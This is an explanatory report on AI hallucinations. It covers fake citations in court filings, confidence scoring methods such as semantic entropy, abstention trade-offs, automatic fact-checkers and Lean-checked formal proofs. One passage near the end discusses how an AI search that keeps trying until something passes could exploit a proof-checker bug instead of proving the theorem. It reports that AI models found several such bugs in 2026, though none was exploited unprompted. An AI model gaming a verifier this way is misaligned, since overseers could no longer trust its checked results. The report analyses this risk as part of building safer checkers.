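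eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) cites a similar ruling from eight days earlier, *Scott v. Federal National Mortgage Association*. A person without a lawyer had filed several fake citations and quotations, and the court surmised that AI had generated them.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a public database of these cases. Published counts show how quickly it has grown.

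| Date | Cases in the database | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 149 | eDiscovery Today |
| December 2025 | 712 | Bloomberg Government |
| June 2026 | 1,545 | *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* |

The December figure comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), which also reports that courts wrote about 90% of those decisions in 2025. The latest count, dated 4 June 2026, comes from *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). The total grew about tenfold in a year, and by more than five cases a day between the last two counts.

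Charlotin counts legal decisions in cases where generative AI produced hallucinated content. Most involve fake citations, but some involve other AI-generated arguments. For each case, he records details such as the court, the date, the kind of person who used the AI, the tool if known, and the outcome. He leaves out fake citations unrelated to AI, but includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

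The database misses invented citations that nobody caught or that no judge wrote about. It also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many court filings involve AI. The total may have grown because more people use AI for legal work, courts have become better at spotting fake citations, or Charlotin has found more of the older decisions. The growth does show that people still file citations without looking them up, despite wide publicity since 2023.

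Some courts now require filings to include verification that the legal authorities they identify "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Lawyers must therefore check citations carefully regardless of how much they trust their AI tools.

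## Can a model signal which of its answers are doubtful?

Most people check only part of what a chatbot tells them. A model could help them choose what to check by marking the answers most likely to be wrong. This requires a confidence score, a number for each answer that tends to be higher when the answer is right.

### Where confidence scores come from

The most direct signal of doubt is the probability that a model assigns to each token as it writes. Low probabilities mean the model had strong alternatives to what it wrote. Software can average these probabilities over the whole answer. But the average also falls when the same fact can be phrased well in several ways, so it mixes doubt about facts with doubt about wording.

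A user can also ask the model how sure it is. This takes almost no extra work and is possible with any chatbot, but a reply such as "90% sure" comes from the same model and may be as wrong as the answer. In a variant called P(True), the software shows the model its own answer, asks whether that answer is true, and records the probability of the token "True".

Another method is to ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree. This also works with any chatbot, but it is slow. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) states that it takes five or more runs per question.

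A developer can instead train a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activations (the numbers a neural network computes while turning a prompt into a reply) and predicts whether the answer is right. A trained probe runs quickly, but it needs access to the activations, so outsiders can build one only for models that anyone can download. Training also requires example answers that people have marked right or wrong, and the probe may fail on questions unlike those in the examples.

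Researchers usually compare confidence scores by their AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". If someone picks one right answer and one wrong answer at random, AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Ahuja's 0.63 for stated confidence on financial documents is an AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

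*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 hallucination detection methods on 17 datasets, using models from the Llama and Qwen families. How well a method worked depended on the task and the model, and the usefulness of a model's stated confidence varied strongly. Methods with access to a model's internals could produce better results but did not always do so. A developer therefore has to test a confidence score on the intended task, as with any other verifier.

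### Semantic entropy, step by step

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with the problem of wording by measuring whether repeated answers agree in meaning. Suppose a model gives five replies to "What is the capital of Australia?":

1. "Canberra"
2. "It's Canberra"
3. "Australia's capital is Canberra"
4. "Sydney"
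5. "Melbourne"

The software first groups the replies by meaning. Two replies belong together if each implies the other, which the software can check with a language model. Here the five replies form groups of three, one and one, so the groups' shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

It then computes the entropy of these shares, a standard measure of how spread out they are:

H = −Σ p ln p = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.95

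The result would be 0 if all five replies meant the same thing, and ln 5, or about 1.61, if all five meant different things. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the result by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which is 0.59 in the example. Without grouping by meaning, five differently worded replies would have an entropy of 1.61 even if all of them named Canberra.

The entropy of the whole set of replies indicates how uncertain the model is about the question. Unlike a majority vote, it does not select an answer.

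In the 2024 tests, Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten replies per question from Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.69 for entropy without the grouping, 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for a probe. The probe did even worse on datasets it had not been trained on, whereas semantic entropy needs no training examples.

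For longer texts, the software splits a reply into claims and has a model write questions that each claim would answer. The original model then answers each question three more times, and the software computes the entropy across those answers and the claim. When Farquhar and colleagues tested this on 150 claims from biographies GPT-4 had written, it separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

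The grouping can go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model answered 1998 in some replies and 1 October 1998 in others. Because the full date implies the year but not vice versa, the software put these replies in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

According to *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), two later methods, Kernel Language Entropy and Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy, replace strict groups with degrees of similarity, so two nearly identical answers no longer count as a full disagreement. A small sample can still miss a meaning that the model would sometimes give. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) describes semantic entropy probes, which are trained to work from the model's activations and so need only one run per question.

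### Why calibration is not enough

The model described earlier, which gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, is calibrated but has no discrimination. The table compares it with a second model that is also right 60% of the time.

| | Same confidence every time | Two levels of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answers and stated confidence | 100 answers at 60% | 60 answers at 90%, 40 at 15% |
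| Right answers | 60 | 54 of the 60, and 6 of the 40 |
| Calibration | Perfect | Perfect |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.88 |

Someone using the second model can ignore the 40 doubtful answers and keep the other 60, 90% of which are right, while users of the first model have no reason to drop one answer before another.

Poor calibration is also easier to repair. If a model assigns 90% confidence to its answers but only 70% of them are right, a developer who has checked a sample can relabel every 90% as 70%. Relabelling can't separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same score.

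Kalai and colleagues use two extreme cases to show that calibration does not measure hallucination. A model that always answers wrongly with 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated, while a model that always answers correctly with 0% confidence never hallucinates but has the worst possible calibration.

### What it costs to abstain

A model can use a confidence score to decline every question that scores below a cut-off. This removes right answers as well as wrong ones, and Yona and colleagues used a simulation to calculate how many. They generated 25,000 artificial answers, 25% of them wrong, and drew the confidence scores from two overlapping distributions, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. They chose the distributions to resemble scores that Nakkiran and colleagues published in 2025, then adjusted the result until its calibration was nearly perfect. The AUROC was 0.71.

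The table shows how many correct answers a model would have to withhold to cut its wrong answers from 25 to 5 in every 100 questions, at that AUROC and at two higher ones.

| AUROC | Right answers discarded | Right answers left, of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% | 36 |
| 0.85 | About 28% | 54 |
| 0.95 or more | Under 5% | Over 71 |

At an AUROC of 0.71, the model still answers 41 questions and gets 5 of them (12%) wrong. With the same score distributions, reducing errors to 5% of the answers given would mean discarding about 97% of the correct answers. The 97% figure depends heavily on the exact shape of the artificial score distributions at the high end.

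Yona and colleagues chose these levels because most published scores for factual questions lie between 0.70 and 0.85. They cite the average of 0.79 from Farquhar and colleagues, a best score of 0.79 for GPT-4 on medical questions (Savage and colleagues, 2025), and 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini on biographies (Kang and colleagues, 2025). They found no method that came near 0.95 on questions that depend on knowledge.

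Those scores come from older models, and a simple check on newer ones did better than the simulation. In the experiment described earlier, Kalai and colleagues made each model abstain if its two answers to a question disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this consistency check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers and 14% of the right ones. In the simulation at 0.71, removing the same share of wrong answers would also remove about 38% of the right ones. The check removed 14% of the right answers for GPT-5 and 27% for Grok 4. The simulation therefore seems too pessimistic for some recent models, but all four models still gave some wrong answers with the check.

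### Telling the model what a mistake costs

How readily a model should abstain depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, but questions rarely state this. Kalai and colleagues propose supplying this information by stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, which they call *open-rubric* grading.

The scoring rule sets a threshold t, the confidence above which it pays to answer. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses

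L = t / (1 − t)

points. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A guess made with 60% confidence then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain. A guess made with 80% confidence scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so it should answer.

An equivalent rule gives 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Guessing at 60% confidence earns 0.6 points on average, which is less than abstaining earns, and guessing at 80% earns 0.8, which is more. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their experiment because it is easier to understand.

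They added the rule to the SimpleQA questions and tested each model with and without the consistency check. The table gives average scores when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point.

| Model | Rule not stated | Rule not stated, with check | Rule stated | Rule stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
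| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule raised every model's score even without the check, and for Grok 4 it helped about as much as the check did. All four models scored highest with both.

The check had lowered accuracy under ordinary grading, but when the question said that wrong answers carried no penalty, models using the check scored 1 or 2 percentage points higher than those without it. This is partly because the researchers changed the procedure. The models now always had to answer, so when a model's two answers disagreed, the researchers had it choose the better one instead of abstaining.

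The models were also overconfident. They abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of their answers were right, although the rule was to answer only when more than 75% confident. The check improved the scores at these penalties too.

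A stated penalty is therefore useful for testing whether a model can adjust its caution, but less useful in ordinary conversation because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, people rarely include a confidence threshold in their questions. They also grade answers only as right, wrong or abstentions, so an answer like "I would guess 1961, but I'm not sure" gets no special credit.

### Expressing doubt instead of abstaining

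Suppose a model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right. Abstaining on all of them would withhold the 60 right answers, while stating them all as facts would mislead the reader 40 times. Yona and colleagues propose that the model give all 100 answers and word them as uncertain. They call this *faithful uncertainty*, meaning that the confidence a model expresses matches its internal confidence.

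They measure internal confidence by repeating the question:

confidence = 1 − share of repeated answers that contradict the claim

If 4 of 10 repeated answers contradict the claim that someone was born in 1961, the model's confidence in that claim is 0.6. An AI judge then estimates the *decisiveness* of the wording, which is the probability that a reader would give the claim after seeing only how the model put it. A reply is faithful to the extent that the two match:

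faithfulness = 1 − average gap between decisiveness and confidence

"He was born in 1961" might have a decisiveness of 0.95, which gives a faithfulness score of 0.65. "I think it was 1961, but I'm not certain" might have a decisiveness of 0.6, which gives a perfect faithfulness score of 1.

A model that is nearly always confident could score well by never hedging. To prevent this, researchers give each level of confidence equal weight when averaging the scores. On that measure, a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence gets 0.5. According to Yona and colleagues, leading models typically get 0.5 to 0.7.

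Some researchers argue that getting a model to signal its doubts faithfully is more achievable than eliminating its errors. A model could avoid every error only if it could distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones, whereas a faithful model only has to report how consistent its answers are. Software can measure that consistency without access to the correct answers. The same signal could help an AI agent decide when to search for information, since current agents often look up facts they could supply without searching.

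Wording that faithfully signals doubt leaves the reader with more work than a correct answer would. Someone who reads "probably 1961" still has to look up the date if it matters, but the word "probably" shows which date needs checking.

One objection is that people prefer decisive answers, and that constant hedging is tiresome and looks incompetent. Yona and colleagues reply that a model can mark only the doubtful part of an answer, such as a single date or line of code, and that creative writing needs no such marks. This would make hedging less annoying, but people might still prefer a model that doesn't hedge. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Kaitlyn Zhou, Jena Hwang and colleagues examined the human preference data that developers use to train models, and found that raters were biased against expressions of uncertainty. Training on such ratings would discourage hedging even where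 it is accurate.

Others think a better probe might still separate truth from error inside the model. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this view in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions that had no answer or whose answer was missing from the supplied text. Just before a model replied, they measured its strongest tendency to start an answer against its strongest tendency to start an "I don't know".

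This comparison separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81. Even so, the models favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues traced this to about 5% of the components in a typical model. Those in the earlier layers pushed the model towards answering, while later ones pushed it towards abstaining, but often too weakly to change the outcome. A small network trained on these components' activations made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did, and abstained needlessly 2.5 times less often.

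These models therefore contained useful information that their answers did not reflect. But recognising that a question has no answer differs from recognising that a remembered date is wrong. Yona and colleagues doubt that a single internal marker of truth covers every rare fact, because probes trained on some kinds of question often fail on others. They also cite an experiment in which training models to confess to misbehaviour did not carry over to hallucinations.

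Models may also learn to hedge in ways that don't reflect their actual uncertainty. For example, a model might hedge whenever a question contains a rare name, whether or not it can answer correctly. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that this problem is unsolved. They suggest changing a model's internal state and checking whether its wording changes to match.

Training makes the problem harder, because an example that teaches a model to say "I'm not sure" about a fact is correct only if the model doesn't know that fact. If the model knows it, or learns it later in training, the example teaches false doubt. Post-training can also make a model more confident than its base version, which makes its hedges a less reliable sign of doubt.

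### How warnings affect readers

Even accurate hedges help only if readers respond to them. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine's replies expressed doubt in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants were less confident in the system and agreed with its answers less often. Their own answers were more accurate, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong ones, though they still accepted some. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

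In the experiments in *Relying on the Unreliable*, participants relied heavily on a model's answers whether it marked them as certain or stated them plainly. A model that hedges only occasionally would therefore lead readers to trust all its other answers. When Zhou, Hwang and colleagues prompted models to express their confidence, an average of 47% of the answers the models marked as confident were wrong.

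In the experiment by Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues, described in the section on trust, readers judged answers more accurately when the wording matched the model's confidence. The researchers adjusted the wording themselves, so the result shows that accurate hedges could help readers, but not that models write them unprompted.

Suppose 80 of a model's 100 answers are right, and it hedges on 15 of the 20 wrong answers and 10 of the 80 right ones. A reader who looks up only the hedged answers makes 25 checks and finds 15 errors. Of the 75 unchecked answers, 5 are wrong, or about 7%. If the model had hedged on 25 answers at random, the reader would have found only 5 errors on average, and 20% of the unchecked answers would be wrong.

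### Errors made with confidence

The model gave the remaining five wrong answers without any sign of doubt. If all five replies about Australia's capital had named Sydney, the semantic entropy would have been 0, the same as if all five had named Canberra. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception from its training text.

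*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) shows how this can happen even when the prompt contains a reason for doubt. A program blocked an answer if the average of three measures was too low: agreement among three replies, agreement after rewording the question, and the share of the answer's words that came from the supplied text. On ten questions where two sources contradicted each other, the program let through seven unjustified answers from GPT-4o, an older model. The model had consistently repeated one source's claim, so all three measures stayed high enough.

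Instructing GPT-4o to abstain when the evidence was insufficient stopped all of these errors, but the model also declined one of the ten questions it could have answered. Ten questions of each kind are too few to estimate rates precisely, but the results show that a model can give the same answer every time even when it has the information it needs to abstain.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, examined how often detectors miss such errors. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, two small open models, factual questions in up to 30 different wordings and with several instructions and sampling settings. They then sorted the questions that a model had first answered wrongly into three groups. An error was recoverable if any version of the question produced the right answer. If none did, they checked whether the model had expressed doubt in any version.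 The remaining errors were persistent, because the model was wrong every time and never expressed doubt. (Kim and colleagues call these errors "confabulations", but Farquhar and colleagues use that word for errors that change from one reply to the next.)

The table shows the average share of errors missed by seven detectors that rely on uncertainty.

| Kind of error | No invitation to say "I don't know" | With an invitation |
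|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 34% | 50% |
| Recoverable by asking differently | 36% | 36% |
| Model expresses doubt in some version | 23% | 31% |

Inviting the models to say "I don't know" reduced persistent errors from 36% of all errors to 4%, so most of them were less firm than they had seemed. The detectors still missed an average of half of those that remained, but their performance varied widely. Detectors that used internal activations were best at finding persistent errors, and those that relied on the model's wording were worst, because the wording expressed no doubt.

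The detectors were best at finding errors on questions where the model would express doubt if asked in the right way. A detector can therefore score well overall while missing many of the errors that most need detecting. Kim and colleagues found that only 23% of recent papers on hallucination treat detecting it as separate from estimating uncertainty.

Persistent errors were also the hardest to correct. Rewriting the answer or adjusting how the model generated it corrected almost none of them. Methods that gave the model outside information corrected about 20% of the persistent errors they detected.

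## What can sources and formal proofs settle?

When a model repeats the same mistake in every sample and never expresses doubt, people need evidence from outside the model to catch the mistake. That evidence is usually a document for a factual claim, and it can be a computer-checked proof for a mathematical one.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

A long answer often mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole answer is of little use. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits an answer into short factual claims and measures the share that a reliable source supports. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, looks for the evidence with web searches. Most later systems follow the same steps, which *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) sets out:

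1. A language model splits each sentence into claims that can be checked separately. "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes" becomes one claim about a birthplace and one about prizes.
2. The software searches Wikipedia or the web for passages that bear on each claim.
3. A model reads each claim next to its passages and labels it, for example as supported or unsupported.
4. The software combines the labels into a verdict on the whole answer.

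Some systems, such as the one in *FactCorrector* (2026), then correct the answer.

The first step is harder than it looks because nobody can check a claim like "She won it again in 1911" without knowing who "she" is and what she won. SAFE fills in the missing details in such claims, then discards those it classifies as irrelevant to the question. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), Song and colleagues objected in 2024 that this filter removes many checkable claims, so any errors in them go uncounted. Their system, VeriScore, uses the surrounding sentences as context and extracts only claims that evidence could settle, which leaves out opinions.

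The usual score is *factual precision*, the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims. An answer with 30 supported claims out of 40 scores 75%. But an answer with a single safe claim scores 100%, so researchers often add a measure of *factual recall*, which is the number of supported claims divided by the number K that a full answer should contain, up to a maximum of 1. They combine precision P and recall R as

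F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If K is 60, the answer with 30 supported claims has a recall of 50% and an F1 of 60%. The answer with one supported claim has an F1 of about 3%.

### How accurate are automatic fact-checkers?

*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared several fact-checkers on two sets of long answers with labelled claims. One set is called VeriFastScore, which is also the name of a 2025 fact-checker. People labelled the other set, FaStFact-Bench. The table gives each checker's false-positive rate, the share of unsupported claims it wrongly passed as supported. The balanced score, out of 100, averages how well a checker identifies supported claims and how well it identifies unsupported ones.

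| Checker | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims passed, VeriFastScore set | Unsupported claims passed, FaStFact-Bench | Balanced score, FaStFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, a small model | None | 89% | 90% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None | 69% | 42% | 72 |
| FActScore | 36 | 57% | 47% | 65 |
| SAFE | 107 | 64% | 66% | 62 |
| VeriFastScore | 16 | 38% | 36% | 65 |
| EAVer, built on Qwen3-8B | 3 | 42% | 36% | 74 |

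Even the best checkers accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. SAFE ran over 100 searches per answer and still accepted about two-thirds of those claims.

EAVer's main advantage is that it needs few searches. Older systems check each claim separately, so they look up the same person or event repeatedly. EAVer groups claims about the same subject, runs one search per group and writes a short note of the evidence, which it can reuse for later claims. It learned to do this from 1,447 worked examples by Claude Opus 4.8, which had the correct labels.

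EAVer also skips the search when it is highly confident about every claim in a group. This saves time but brings back the problem of confident errors, because it may never look up a common misconception.

Suppose 2% of claims are false, and the reader of the 40-claim report uses a somewhat better checker that flags 80% of false claims and 5% of true ones.

| | Claims, on average | Flagged | Not flagged |
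|---|---|---|---|
| False | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| True | 39.2 | 1.96 | 37.24 |
| Total | 40 | 2.6 | 37.4 |

The reader gets about 2.6 flags per report, and about a quarter of them mark real errors. Looking up the flagged claims takes about 5 minutes at 2 minutes each, compared with 80 for the whole report. If the reader corrects every error found this way, 0.16 errors remain on average, and the chance of a flawless report rises from 45% to 85%. Checking a random half of the claims raised it only to 67%.

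If a checker missed 40% of false claims, which is close to EAVer's measured rates, an average of 0.32 errors per report would remain and 73% of reports would have no errors. The comparison with EAVer is rough because an unsupported claim in a benchmark is not always false.

Most flags are false alarms because true claims far outnumber false ones. If 0.2% of claims were false, the checker would still raise about two flags per report, but only 3% of them would mark real errors.

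False alarms are also a reason to be careful with automatic correction. In the example, software that rewrote every flagged claim would change about three true claims for every false one. It is safer to change a claim only when a source contradicts it and supplies the right information.

### When does a citation support a claim?

A citation can fail to support a claim even if the cited document exists. Suppose an answer dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2018 and cites a real news article that dates it to 2019. The link works and the article is on the right subject, but it contradicts the claim.

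A quick search can show that a document exists, but checking whether it supports a claim requires reading it. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) instructs an AI judge to label a claim "supported" only if the passages match its subject, relationship, value and period, and agree on whether the statement is positive or negative. The judge must label the claim "contradicted" if the passages support an incompatible value, and "not enough information" otherwise.

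Some software uses similarity as a quick substitute for this reading. The system in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) answers questions that take several rounds of searching, then scores each claim c in its answer by

R(c) = the highest value, over all retrieved documents d, of sim(x, d) × sim(c, d)

where x is the question, sim measures how similar two texts are in meaning, and negative products count as zero. The system then drops claims that score below a threshold, which its developers set using examples that an AI judge has labelled. The score is quick to compute, but it measures whether a document is about the same thing as the claim. "The regulator approved the vaccine" and "the regulator rejected the vaccine" are about the same thing, so an article reporting the approval could give both a high score.

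A claim may also be true even if no retrieved passage supports it. Search engines return short extracts, and the evidence may be elsewhere in the document. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes a system called FaStFact that collects longer sections of documents for this reason. A search that finds nothing is only weak evidence for a claim that something does not exist, such as the claim that no study links a given drug to kidney damage.

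An answer that repeats a source's mistake will pass even a perfect comparison with that source. Sources can also conflict. *FactCorrector* defines a claim as supported if at least one passage clearly backs it, so if two websites give different birthdays for the same person, both dates are supported, although at most one is right. The developer has to decide which source takes priority, perhaps an official record over a fan page, or a newer report over an older one if the facts have changed.

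Comparing a claim with sources therefore settles whether it agrees with those sources. That is often all a user needs, for example when checking a summary of a contract, but for claims about the world the comparison is only as reliable as the sources.

### How a computer checks a proof

There are few documents to check a new mathematical claim against, and models write false proofs as fluently as true ones. *Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark that gave models false theorems to prove. The strongest model tested wrote "proofs" for about 29% of them instead of pointing out the error.

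A formal proof avoids the need to judge whether an argument is convincing. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines it as a proof that someone, in practice a computer, has checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. A very short one looks like this:

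```lean
theorem add_nothing (n : ℕ) : n + 0 = n := rfl
```

The part before `:=` is the statement that adding 0 to any natural number n leaves it unchanged. The part after it is the proof, `rfl`, which is enough because the two sides are equal by the definition of addition. If someone changed the statement to `n + 0 = n + 1`, Lean would reject the proof.

Longer proofs use commands that search for missing steps. These commands are complicated and may contain mistakes, so Lean checks their output. According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, they produce a complete record of the proof, which then goes to a small program called the *kernel*. The kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. A faulty command can waste time, but it can't make a false theorem pass unless the kernel is faulty too.

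However, a Lean proof must include every step, even those that people leave out because they seem obvious. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) quotes a 2005 estimate that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took a person a 40-hour week. Few mathematicians had time for this in their ordinary work. Language models have changed that by writing the formal proofs.

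### A very large search with a sound checker

If a verifier never accepts a wrong candidate, the success formula from the section on extra candidates reduces to

S = 1 − (1 − tp)^N

where p is the solve rate, t the true-positive rate and N the number of candidates. As N grows, S approaches 100%, provided that t and p are above zero. The table compares such a verifier with one that accepts 1 in 1,000 wrong candidates. In both cases, 1 candidate in 10,000 is right and the verifier accepts 90% of right ones.

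| Candidates | Success with no false positives | Success with 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 59% | 8% |
| 50,000 | 99% | 8% |

A false-positive rate of 0.1% would be excellent for an AI judge, but it still limits success to 8% when right answers are this rare. A sound proof checker removes that limit. If the theorem is false, p in the formula is zero, and no number of attempts will produce a valid proof.

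OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, shows how large such a search can be. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that they do.

OpenAI did not know which answer was right, so it gave different groups of AI agents different versions of the problem. Some tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents over from other famous problems, gave them this result, and passed useful ideas between the groups.

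The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and found its answer 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on Navier–Stokes produced about 130 billion tokens, which would take a person over 700 years of nonstop reading. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then needed another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence that the result is correct.

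The formula describes this search only loosely, because it assumes independent attempts with the same chance of success, whereas these agents shared ideas and people directed them towards promising work. OpenAI also says that Lean checked one finished argument at the end, rather than thousands of complete proofs. Either way, the check lets people know that the theorem in the Lean file is true without reading the 130 billion tokens or trusting the agents that wrote them.

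*The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* estimates that formalising the 166-page paper by hand would have taken 132,800 hours, assuming that a page of research takes 20 times as much work as a textbook page. Comparing this with 17 hours overstates the saving, because the 132,800 hours are working time, while the 17 hours are elapsed time and involved a lot of computing. A reader commenting on the post put the cost of that computing at $1–2 million, roughly a tenth of what the mathematicians' time would have cost. Both figures are guesses, but a tenfold saving would still be large.

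### Faults in the checker

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The disproof was invalid, and Lean accepted it only because of a bug in the kernel.

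de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what went wrong. Leonardo de Moura created Lean. In certain complicated definitions, the kernel failed to check one part of an expression, so someone could hide an invalid step there. Three days after Kumar's post, Kiran Gopinathan used the bug to write a short proof of a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the same trick could have "proved" any theorem. Lean's developers issued a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

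The disproof had also passed nanoda, a second checker that another programmer had written independently. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who works on a rival proof assistant, compares a second checker to towing a spare car that then fails to start. He knows of no case in which a second checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura replies that the false proof needed two unrelated bugs, one in each program, and that nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs in a newer version. Independent checkers make a false proof harder to construct, but only if users keep them up to date.

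A tiny fault in a proof checker matters more as searches grow. If a hard theorem takes a million attempts to prove and a bug takes a thousand to find, a system that keeps trying until something passes will probably find the bug first. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) considers this a theoretical worry so far, having seen no AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. But AI models found several bugs in Lean's checkers in 2026.

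The response was to prove a checker correct. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that Lean now includes con-leche, a checker that Claude models wrote and proved consistent under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. "Consistent" means that it can't accept a proof of a contradiction, as long as standard set theory contains no contradiction. When Levent Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

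The proof of consistency covers con-leche's code, but not the compiler that turns it into a running program. Lean therefore also includes a version written in another programming language, Rust, with a different compiler. A false proof would have to pass both versions. The false-positive rate is not zero, but it is far lower than that of any AI judge or test suite.

### Is it the right statement?

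Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but a person still has to decide whether that statement is the theorem they care about.

Fermat's Last Theorem shows how a small slip can change a statement. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a Lean version that looks right but leaves out the word "positive". That version is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

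People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the false version. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If it accidentally covered only n = 4, it would be true and far easier to prove, and Lean would accept the proof.

In August 2026, Claude agents proved the full Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. According to Anthropic, the agents worked largely on their own for eleven days, and people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal. A mathematician can check that line in a minute. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) confirms that the statement requires a, b and c to be positive, and that the proof uses only Lean's standard assumptions.

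The rest of the project was about 13 million lines long. Anthropic asked the mathematician who writes the Xena blog to look at it. The check ran out of memory on an ordinary computer and needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, but nobody had to understand the 13 million lines to run them.

Other statements are much longer because they depend on definitions that Lean's main library does not yet contain. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof is one of the longest in mathematics. Understanding the formal statement requires reading about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and the Xena post mentions no one who claims to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a mistaken definition would probably have made the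 theorem false.

Sometimes the Lean file proves a different result from the paper. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena counts about 38 papers, out of 290 theorems with Lean code, whose code does not state the main theorem. One paper presents a proof of a conjecture from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that it did. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers translated into Lean, warns that people still need to compare its formal statements with the originals.

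DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, distinguish between representing a theorem correctly and following the steps of its original proof. A formal proof can represent the theorem correctly without following those steps. Asher found that in the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, some intermediate results are narrower than those in the published papers or use different definitions. None of these differences turned out to be a mathematical error.

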